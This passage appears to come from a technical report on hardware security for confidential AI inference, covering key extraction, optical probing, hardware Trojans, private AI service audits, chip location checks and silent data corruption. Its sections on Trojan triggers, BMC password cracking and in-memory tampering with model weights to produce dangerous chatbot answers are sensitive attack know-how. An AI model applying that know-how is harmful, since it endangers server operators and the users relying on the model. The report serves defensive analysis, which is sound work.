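Still, an attacker who can burn fuses can sometimes work out the secret they held. Suppose the secret is 1010, where 1 means burnt. Burning the first fuse again changes nothing, but burning the second makes the secret 1110, which changes the chip's public key. By watching for changes in the public key, an attacker could in principle reconstruct the original bits. A separate lock on the secret, or a check that rejects altered values, would prevent this. Burning some fuse might also re-enable a debugging feature that exposes the key. No one has shown either attack on a GA100, and the H100 has a newer root of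 trust that Kate did not test.

The evidence against AMD is stronger for device keys. TechRadar reports that researchers at TU Berlin used voltage glitching in 2021 to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC server chips. When others extended the technique to a newer desktop chip in 2025, AMD replied that voltage glitching was outside the threat model. An attacker needs only one chip, which can be their own, as with the key taken in TEE.fail.

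### Reading a chip with light

AMD published two bulletins in 2026 about optical probing of its older FPGAs. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer defines by loading a configuration file. Customers can encrypt the file to protect the design in it, which may be valuable, and the chip decrypts the file while loading it.

*Leakback CRC*, the paper behind the February bulletin, describes an attack that exploits a reliability feature. The chip keeps reading its own decrypted configuration to check for accidental errors, so an observer sees the same data repeatedly. The paper reports reconstructing the whole circuit description. The attack could not recover data that changes while the chip runs, because the check does not cover that data.

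AMD's September bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), concerns customers who build their own decryption circuit inside the FPGA. The decrypted file passes through an internal port, where the researcher Antonio Saavedra read it with light. The test used one Artix-7 chip, but AMD believes related families have the same weakness.

AMD gave the same answer both times. Its *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) places the attack outside the threat model for these chips, and the September bulletin adds that the attack requires unrestricted access to the back of the die and the kind of equipment that laboratories use to analyse failed chips. AMD advises customers at higher risk to consider enclosures that respond to tampering, or coatings that make the chip hard to unpack. This is reasonable advice for a company that owns its machines, but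 the hospital rents its server and can't coat the chips.

These experiments do not show that anyone could read an H100 in the same way. The FPGAs were made on a 28-nanometre process, while NVIDIA's recent GPUs are made on a 4-nanometre-class process. Near-infrared light has a wavelength of around 1,000 nanometres, so even with very good optics one spot covers many transistors. An attacker can partly compensate by repeating a measurement, and can do so many times if the chip uses its device secret at every start.

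Another AMD notice is more relevant to the unencrypted memory inside the H100's package. Some large FPGAs consist of several dies side by side, and the connections between them carry the configuration unencrypted. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* acknowledges that someone who takes the package apart can read it there. The FPGA design treated those connections as internal, as NVIDIA does the wires to its memory stacks. AMD has a mitigation for the FPGAs. The notice does not cover how hard it would be to keep a GPU running with its package open, which a thief of weights would have to do.

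### A sensor on the back

In November 2026 AMD announced its Versal TR chips, in which a second die full of sensors covers the entire back of the main die, which is otherwise exposed. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which carries AMD's announcement, the sensor die detects physical attacks, and the chip will not start if someone has removed or tampered with that die. AMD also added a second type of glitch detector, which catches disturbances on two supply lines at once.

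AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, so no outsider has been able to attack the product yet. AMD warns in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and the protection covers only specified attacks, which the public product page does not list. The French institute CEA-Leti had already shown a shield for the back of a chip in 2017, but such shields have been expensive and made to order.

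Versal TR chips are for defence systems, network equipment and industrial controls, and are much less powerful than a data-centre GPU. A GPU sheds hundreds of watts of heat through its back, so putting a second die there would probably be harder. AMD's threat model for its EPYC server processors still excludes physical attacks. A shield also does not protect against flaws already in the chip when it leaves the factory.

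### How small a hidden circuit can be

Most chip companies, including NVIDIA, pay another company to manufacture their designs. They send the factory a layout file that gives the shape of every transistor and wire. Someone at the factory could alter this file to add a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a circuit.

The smallest known changes to a chip add no components. Transistors work because makers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into the silicon. One type gives the silicon a surplus of electrons and the other a shortage. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that swapping the dopant type in a few places can make a logic gate output a constant 1 without changing the wires or the outlines of the transistors.

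They applied this to a design based on Intel's random number generator, which keeps 256 random bits and runs them through AES. Their Trojan fixes all but 32 of those bits. AES still scrambles the result, so the output looks random and passes NIST's standard statistical tests. But an attacker now has to search only 2³² possible keys, about 4.3 billion, instead of 2¹²⁸, and can do so in seconds. The generator's built-in self-test does not detect the Trojan because it compares only a short checksum, and the attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still matches.

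In an attestation chip, this could expose the signing key through the secret number used to make each signature, as in WireTap. With a generator like this one, an attacker could test every candidate for that number against a single published report, without physical access to the server.

Dopant Trojans can be detected, but only by an examiner who destroys the chip and looks for them with the right technique. *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* reports, from an experiment on a purpose-built chip, that the two types of dopant look different under an electron microscope or an ion beam because of the same voltage contrast that reveals antifuses. Becker and colleagues had thought that dopant changes would be extremely difficult to see.

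A second design hides from testing instead. A Trojan usually needs a trigger, an unlikely event that sets it off, and a digital trigger that counts events takes hundreds of gates. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, replaced all of them with one added gate containing capacitors, which store charge. Every time a nearby wire switches, a small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one. The larger one's voltage rises by

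ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the sizes of the small and large capacitors, V is the supply voltage and V₀ is the voltage already reached. If C₂ is nine times C₁ and the supply is 1 volt, the first switch adds 0.1 volts, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. A threshold of half a volt takes seven switches. Charge also leaks away all the time, so occasional switching never reaches the threshold, while a program that makes the wire switch rapidly does. The circuit then changes one stored bit, which gives an ordinary program full control of the processor.

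Yang, Hicks and colleagues had a processor manufactured with this Trojan in it. Their trigger program activated the Trojan, but a varied set of ordinary test programs did not. Checks on the digital design can't find the Trojan because it does not appear in that design.

The dopant Trojan is hard to see, but it can't easily include a complicated trigger, so it is active from the start and a good functional test has some chance of exposing it. The capacitor Trojan will almost certainly escape testing, but physical inspection could reveal it because it occupies a spot that the layout file shows as empty.

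These are laboratory examples. Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan. Few people had been looking, so this is only weak evidence that none existed.

### Comparing a chip with its design file

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of whether physical examination can find hardware Trojans. It used four real chips, each from a different manufacturing generation, and their layout files. Manufacturing altered chips would have been costly, so a red team altered the files instead, which made the genuine chips appear to contain Trojans. A blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the bottom layer with an electron microscope and compared the images with the files.

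Chips are built from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. Filler cells, which do nothing, occupy the gaps. In each chip, four of the changes put a working cell where the file showed filler, and six swapped one working cell for another. The blue team's software looked for the first kind by checking for electrical contacts, which filler cells lack, and for the second by comparing every cell with a reference picture of its type.

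| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is a very good result, and 517 false alarms are few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. The software found every added cell, which suggests that imaging could catch a Trojan like A2, at least in the chip generations tested.

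The 28-nanometre chip is the worrying one, because half of the replaced cells went undetected. Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and software to improve detection. But the cells may also be more alike in some designs, and sharper images would help less there.

Current AI chips would take much longer to examine. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, while the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was 0.962 square millimetres. At the same pace, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years. The H100's circuits are also much finer, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the time to about 14 years. At the false-alarm rate found on the 28-nanometre chip, every hundred million cells would also produce about 25,000 false alarms. Several microscopes could share the work, and an examiner could start with the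 small area that holds the root of trust. However, a Trojan could be elsewhere, such as in the firewall that keeps the host out of GPU memory.

Designers can instead harden a chip's layout before manufacture to leave less room for a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and three experts tried to insert Trojans into them. Even the most carefully optimised layouts kept some exploitable weakness.

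An examined chip can't go back into a server, so buyers can examine only a sample. If one chip in a hundred were altered, examining ten would have only about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. A factory Trojan is likely to be in many chips, because altering only a few would take a separate set of expensive masks. Someone who swaps chips during shipping can target just a few. The method also requires the chip's layout file, which NVIDIA is not going to give to a hospital.

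### What an open design lets others check

Two projects publish designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan, led by Google and the non-profit company lowRISC, is a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started in 2022, is a block that a company can build into its own processor or GPU.

Anyone can read the circuit description of either one, look for back doors, test how it handles keys and apply the formal checks described in the previous section. None of this is possible with the security processors in an H100. An open design also lets outsiders criticise how secrets are stored. Caliptra keeps its device secret scrambled in the fuses, and unscrambling it requires a second secret supplied by the chip maker, so reading the fuses alone is not enough to recover it. The owner can also burn in random bits of their own after delivery. Someone who copied the device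 secret at the factory would then still lack part of what the owner's key depends on.

But several steps separate the published files from the finished chip. The company that uses Caliptra supplies the fuses, the source of randomness and the wiring to the rest of the processor, and it can alter any of these or get them wrong. Software turns the circuit description into a layout, using cell designs that factories normally keep confidential. The factory then makes the chip, and somebody writes the secrets into it. An attestation report can identify the firmware that Caliptra started, but it can't show that the circuit running it is the published one.

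An open design helps a physical examiner, who could try to reconstruct the circuit from images of the chip and compare it with the public description. The block is also small compared with a GPU, so imaging it would take a more realistic amount of time. Someone would still have to do the examination, and there is little public evidence about such work at these feature sizes.

### Two disputes about undisclosed behaviour

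On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain, with supporting documents, what the agency called back-door security risks in the H20, a reduced version of the Hopper GPU made for the Chinese market. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. It did not publish an altered circuit, suspicious firmware or a recorded message from an H20.

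NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a blog post on 5 August that kill switches and hidden access would benefit hackers and hostile states. His argument is a reason for NVIDIA not to build such features, but it isn't evidence about whether the H20 has them. NVIDIA did not publish firmware source code or circuit designs that would have let others check.

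Neither side produced conclusive evidence, but China's claim would have been easier to prove. One captured command that disabled an H20 would have been enough, while NVIDIA could not have proved that no such command exists without opening its firmware and chips to inspection. China based its claim on what American politicians wanted and what NVIDIA might be able to build, which is weak evidence about a product already on sale. A hospital in Europe has the same difficulty checking the chip as the Chinese agency, even if it is less suspicious.

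The second dispute produced much better evidence. Some of AMD's Ryzen desktop processors could encrypt all of main memory under a setting called TSME. In April 2026 Ben Kilpatrick, a Linux hobbyist, installed a new operating system on a computer with a Ryzen 7 9700X and ran a program that checks hardware security features. The program reported that encrypted memory was not supported, even though TSME was still on and the program had earlier reported the same computer's memory as encrypted. Jacobs describes what happened next in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs*.

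Kilpatrick persuaded MSI, the maker of the motherboard, to investigate. Consumer Ryzen chips reported support for encryption with an older version of AGESA, the start-up firmware that AMD supplies to motherboard makers, but not with version 1.2.7.0. Chips from AMD's business line, Ryzen PRO, reported support with both. MSI's engineers then put one chip of each kind into the same board with the same settings, including encryption set to "enabled". An internal flag that turns encryption on was true for the business chip but false for the consumer chip.

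One AMD engineer suggested switching the setting off and on again. When shown the flag and asked whether the limit was in the silicon or the firmware, another said they had no more information to share. AMD replied by email that the feature applies only to PRO processors, but in 2020 an AMD engineer had written that a consumer Ryzen 3700X should support it.

MSI's swap test is good evidence that the firmware treats the two kinds of chip differently, and anyone with the parts can repeat it. It does not show whether AMD made the change on purpose. FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in Jacobs's account, points out that AMD's vague replies fit an accident as well as a decision. The older "encrypted" readings came from status reports, and nobody in that account inspected the memory itself to see whether the data was unreadable.

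This case shows that a setting records what the owner requested, and that firmware can ignore the request without reporting it. Kilpatrick noticed only because he checked the status separately. These Ryzen machines are not confidential servers, and the case is not evidence about SEV-SNP.

### Algorithms fixed in silicon

A chip can match its design and still become unsafe if somebody breaks an algorithm it depends on. NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's SEV-SNP sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve signatures on a 384-bit curve, and Intel's SGX and TDX use a 256-bit curve. AMD's certificates above the device key use RSA, an older kind of signature that is also common for start-up firmware. NVIDIA's open driver code reserves 384 bytes, the length of a 3,072-bit RSA signature, for the signature on the H100's GSP loader.

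A large enough quantum computer could break both kinds, so NIST has standardised replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, that use different mathematics. Two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are signature schemes.

How easily a chip can switch signature algorithms depends on where the old one is stored. The code that runs first, including its method of checking the next piece of firmware, is in read-only memory, so no update can change it. An attacker who could forge signatures under the old algorithm could make the chip accept malicious firmware for as long as the chip is in use.

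Later stages are easier to replace. The device secret is only a string of random bits, so updated firmware could use it to derive an ML-DSA key instead of an elliptic-curve one. The maker would then have to certify the new key, after confirming that the request came from a genuine chip. The chip could prove this by signing the request with its old key, but only while the old signature scheme is still secure. A smaller problem is that an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a signature on the 384-bit curve, and may not fit the space that existing firmware and protocols allow.

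New designs are starting to address this. OpenTitan's boot code can check an SLH-DSA signature, and Caliptra's second version added ML-DSA. AMD's Versal TR will let customers use several signature algorithms during start-up. If a chip requires valid signatures from two different algorithms, an attacker has to break both.

That precaution is worth having because new algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It also improved on known attacks against versions of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither result affects systems in use. A practical attack on full AES would be far worse for these chips than one on signatures, because their memory encryption engines are fixed circuits.

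On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public and say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The US National Security Agency had spoken that week of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

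The companies name no algorithm in their joint statement, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the signatures in attestation reports or boot code are affected. Both companies had planned their own switch to post-quantum cryptography for several years from now, but have moved it up to the first half of 2027. They can make the switch for software and network connections, but where a server's first boot code accepts only an older signature, switching requires buying a new chip.

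## Observation of deployed services and server fleets

Apple, Google and Meta already run models on this kind of hardware to handle people's private requests. Evidence of how the hardware fares in ordinary use comes from audits of these services and from operators' and researchers' observations of large server fleets.

### The services and what auditors found

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* (2026) recounts that Apple originally promised in 2024 that the servers would use a person's data only to answer the request, store none of it, and keep it inaccessible even to Apple. The first PCC servers used Apple's own chips, each with a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds the device key. Apple publishes the servers' software for researchers to examine, and an iPhone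 sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in a public log.

According to Apple's 2024 description of the system, staff photograph each server's components at high resolution, seal the case and arm a tamper switch. They inspect the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues the certificate that iPhones require only after this second inspection. Users can't check any of this from their phones, so Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this provisioning system. Such an audit is useful for testing whether the controls worked as described over some period, but it doesn't involve trying to break in.

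PCC also makes it less rewarding to tamper with a single server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, which are chosen without knowledge of who the user is. An attacker who controlled one server would get requests from random users and couldn't direct a particular person's data to it. A hospital that rents its own server doesn't get this protection, because all the requests on that server come from the hospital.

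In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) lists the components as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in CC mode, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA specifies that the GPUs are Blackwell models. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Any component that an attacker could exploit to extract user data must have its software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

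The second root is a sensible answer to TEE.fail, in which one stolen Intel key was enough to sign any TDX report. An attacker would now also need a matching statement from another company's chip, and the ledger should expose a machine that Apple never enrolled. It is less clear how much this helps against an interposer inside an enrolled server, because DDRop made a genuine Intel processor sign a false measurement, and the Titan chip in the same machine might detect nothing wrong. Moving from Apple's chips to TDX servers also gave up a physical advantage. Apple's chips have their memory on the processor package, while TDX servers use plug-in modules of the kind that both attacks tapped.

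MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple did not have the full set of protections ready at the announcement and planned to add them gradually during beta testing. Apple also promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

Outside researchers have found at least one serious flaw in PCC. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal, an error that lets an attacker's input reach files outside the intended folder. Apple registered it as CVE-2026-20685 and paid $150,000. Memory encryption would not prevent an ordinary programming mistake like this one, and attestation would report the flawed code as the expected software.

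Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI accelerators. AMD's memory encryption and isolation protect the CPU side, while the TPU side relies on a locked-down platform without administrator access. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system that year and found that someone could, under some conditions, identify a user by measuring timing in the relay that hides users' addresses. Google considered the risk low because the relay mixes traffic from so many users. NCC Group also found three faults in the attestation code that could let an attacker disrupt the service. It concluded that the design limits exposure to outsiders well, unless Google as a whole organisation decides otherwise. The same exception applies to any service in which one company designs the accelerator, writes the software and owns the building.

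Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs in CC mode. Besides the reusable attestation reports described earlier, the Trail of Bits auditors found that the protected machine loaded some configuration values after it had been measured, so an attacker could have used them to run other code without changing the measurement. They also found that the hypervisor could give the machine unmeasured descriptions of virtual hardware. Meta fixed the main faults before launch, but the relay weakness became known afterwards.

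AI laboratories have been slower to offer the public anything similar. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design for confidential inference rather than a running service that somebody can audit.

| Service | Chip features | Open to inspection | Outside findings | Control of physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC on Apple chips | Secure Enclave, attested start-up | Software and a public log | Path traversal flaw, audit of provisioning | Component imaging, sealed cases, tamper switches |
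| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | TDX, Blackwell CC mode, Titan | Software and research access promised | Research programme planned at launch | Google's data centres, ledger of machines |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD TEE, hardened TPU platform | Technical description and audit report | Timing leak in relay, three attestation faults | Google's data centres |
| Meta Private Processing | SEV-SNP, NVIDIA CC mode | Software hashes in an outside log | Unmeasured inputs, reusable reports, relay weakness | Meta's list of authorised hosts in an outside log |

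The auditors found most of the faults in the software around the TEE, and exploiting these faults did not require an exotic attack on the chip. This is partly because the auditors were software firms hired to review source code for a few weeks, and none of them opened a chip.

### Lists of known machines

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so operators have had to deal with those attacks themselves. Most try to show that the server is somewhere an attacker can't reach.

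The simplest method is for a customer to accept attestation reports only from servers on an approved list. Each Intel server has its own certificate for the key that authenticates its reports, so the list can identify servers by their certificates. If an attacker forges a report with a key taken from a server that isn't on the list, as in TEE.fail, the report still traces back to that server's certificate and the customer rejects it. The customer then depends on the physical security of only the listed servers, perhaps a few thousand machines.

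Intel suggests that platform owners write the list themselves by identifying their own certificates. This works well against a stranger with a stolen key, but it relies on the operator to vouch for its own machines.

Members of Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain and confidential computing companies, check that a server is in a named data centre and record its processor's identifier in a shared public registry. Chuang and colleagues cite the alliance as an example of the measures blockchain services adopted after TEE.fail. A related research design goes further by tying the confidential virtual machine's report to a second security chip in the same server, so that an operator can't pair a report from one machine with proof of another machine's location.

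All these lists depend on an honest person having checked the right server. They also depend on nobody having extracted the key before the server was listed, because a stolen key keeps working afterwards. A server's entry must be removed when the operator sells or scraps it. A list limits who could carry out a physical attack, mainly to the data centre's staff and suppliers, but a technician with access to the racks can still install an interposer.

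### Checking a chip's location by the speed of light

Governments have a different reason to locate chips, which is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by importing chips legally into a third country and shipping them on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to detect such smuggling with landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply.

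Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the challenge, the signal has gone there and back, so

distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Forwarding the challenge from a computer in Malaysia to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen doesn't help, since the trip takes just as long.

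Real connections are slower than this ideal because cables follow indirect routes, routers add delays, and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. A chip in its expected location may therefore fail a strict test, but loosening the test may allow the chip to be anywhere across half a continent. Landmarks close to the expected location reduce the problem.

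The test also assumes that the signing key is still secret and inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could send the GPU to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to sign the replies.

Locating a chip by network delay may be accurate enough for an export official, who wants to know which country the chip is in and may accept an error of a few hundred kilometres. It is little help to the hospital, which needs to know that the server is in a locked room, because network delay can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a garage across the street.

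### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025 NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install to monitor power use, temperature and errors. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, adds that the software would also estimate a chip's location, about as precisely as other internet services can, from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers.

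On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. It was under pressure from Congress over chips that had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the results will support audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

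NVIDIA says the tool runs a small open-source program on each server, which collects readings and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the program also requests a signed attestation, daily or on demand, and NVIDIA's service compares the measurements with the expected values. Hopper GPUs don't support this check, so NVIDIA has only the program's readings for the H100 and H200.

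A cloud company controls the server on which the program runs, so one that wanted to hide something could disconnect the program or try to feed it false readings. A valid attestation proves that a genuine GPU answered, but it locates the GPU only if somebody times the signed reply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has given neither a timetable nor the exact method of verifying location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed penalties. The figure of 100,000 GPUs therefore measures how widely customers have installed the tool, not how many diverted chips it would catch.

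According to NVIDIA's installation notes, Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies only to systems that are not in confidential computing (CC) mode. A cloud company that runs the tool on all its servers would still have to attest the hospital's confidential GPU separately.

### The Chip Security Act

A US bill would require some form of chip tracking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of enactment. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered a choice of methods: on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, timed replies to a landmark server, or another method the Secretary of Commerce approved.

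The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the work will require ten more government employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

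By November the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence legislation, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes the requirement as a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still has to pass the defence package, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

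The wording affects chip design. If regulators accept an inventory list and an occasional visit, chip makers don't need to change their chips. If regulators require timed, signed replies, export enforcement will depend on the same device keys that protect the hospital's privacy, and smugglers will have a strong commercial reason to extract those keys.

### A compromise below the operating system

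In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that someone who controls a server's supporting hardware can change the responses users receive from a model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the work, which targeted NVIDIA's computing platform, as a partnership with NVIDIA. Eclypsium sells protection for AI infrastructure and firmware, so it benefits if the result alarms customers.

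*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes two of the results. In one test, a model with altered weights told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another, the attack greatly raised the probability a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The attacker starts from a network that can reach either the server's data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles networking and storage, or its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer through which administrators manage the server remotely. With access to the DPU, the attacker can read and change the machine's memory, including the model's weights, in less than a minute. Checking the model's file on disk would not reveal the change, because the attacker alters the copy already in memory.

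The demonstration also required certain security settings to be off. An NVIDIA spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical, said they contained nothing new to the industry, and noted that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Both companies may be right, since specialists have long known that a device with direct access to memory can rewrite a program, but an answer about chest pain makes the consequence much easier to grasp. Unlike Rowhammer, which flips bits that may or may not have a useful effect, this method lets the attacker choose the new weights.

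Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found 36,872 server management controllers reachable from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out data derived from a password before anyone had logged in. An attacker can test password guesses against that data offline, without the server detecting it. The researchers judged that about a third of the passwords could be recovered using public word lists or predictable factory formats.

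Many of the controllers came from Supermicro, whose factory passwords are ten capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities in an estimated one hour. Lava tested two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines and recovered both passwords. A separate survey in Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* found about 51,000 devices responding to the same management protocol, 23,000 to 25,000 of which gave out crackable hashes. It also says some affected devices carry a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

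These surveys count machines carelessly left reachable, so they probably overstate the problem at Apple or Google and may understate it inside private networks. They also don't count successful changes to a model.

A confidential virtual machine should withstand an intruder at this level because it treats the host and its devices as hostile. But the Fabricked attack starts with a dishonest operator replacing the motherboard's firmware, and a management controller can install firmware remotely. On a server without AMD's fix, a remote intruder could exploit a weak management password to replace the firmware and begin the same attack.

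### Chips that make mistakes on their own

Some processors give wrong answers even without an attacker. When the chip reports no error, engineers call this silent data corruption. The cause is usually a small manufacturing defect or wear that affects only certain calculations, sometimes only at a certain temperature or voltage.

If a faulty multiplier computes 7 × 8 as 58, error-correcting code in memory doesn't catch the error, because it computes its check bits from the 58 and so preserves the wrong value. Encryption preserves it too, and attestation doesn't check results.

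Two studies in 2021 made the problem widely known. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook traced missing database files to a single processor core. When a program computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ on that core, the result was 0 instead of 156. Software used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it. The company found hundreds of faulty processors in its fleet.

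In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core made an AES error that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, but any other core decrypted it to gibberish. A self-test that encrypted and decrypted data on that core would have passed, and the owner would have discovered the fault only after moving the data to another core.

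GPUs have more arithmetic circuits to go wrong, and training uses thousands of them together. In its 2023 report on Gemini, Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is

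16,384 × 54 / 365 ≈ 2,400 GPU-years, or one recognised case per 400 GPU-years

This count includes only cases that stopped the job and that engineers recognised, so the true rate was probably higher. An average per GPU is also a little misleading, because a defective chip may make such an error every day while a sound one may never make it. In 2025, Meta's engineers gave a more useful figure of roughly one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a hospital's eight-GPU server has about a 0.8% chance of having a faulty GPU.

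Wrong sums often go unnoticed because neural networks tolerate small errors. One slightly wrong product among 4,096 barely changes the total, and even a larger error may leave the same token with the highest score. If the token changes, the reply usually still reads well. In training, an error can spread because GPUs combine their results, and every copy of the model then receives the damaged weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy machines with ones that a cloud company had withdrawn as faulty. Most errors were small, but training on the faulty machines could still drift to different weights, and the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) sometimes jumped.

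Operators look for bad chips mainly by running calculations with known answers. Meta runs long tests when a server is out of service and very short ones alongside normal work. The short tests cover the fleet much sooner but miss some faults that the long ones find. For Gemini, Google scanned idle machines and repeated suspicious training steps. Repeating a step works as a check only if the software is deterministic, so that a second run should give exactly the same numbers.

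Another check works during the calculation. It can be shown with the matrices used earlier to explain Freivalds' test, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Adding up the columns of A gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by B gives (62, 72). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns also add up to 62 and 72. If a faulty circuit returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72, which reveals the error.

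This is Freivalds' test with a fixed row of ones in place of random numbers. That is good enough for accidental errors, but an attacker could choose errors that cancel, such as adding 1 to one entry and subtracting 1 from the entry below it. With floating-point numbers, the check also has to allow for rounding, so it misses errors smaller than the allowance.

CC mode complicates this work a little. An operator can test a GPU between customers but can't check a customer's results for errors while CC mode is on. The software inside the protected machine has to run those checks itself, and the customer has to decide whether to tell the operator about a bad chip.

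### How much silence counts for

Companies look for faulty chips systematically, so the failure rates they find are good evidence of how often chips fail. Nobody has a comparable test for physical attacks on TEEs. There is no well-known case of an interposer attack on a confidential server in a commercial data centre, which may mean that no one has tried one or that no one has noticed one.

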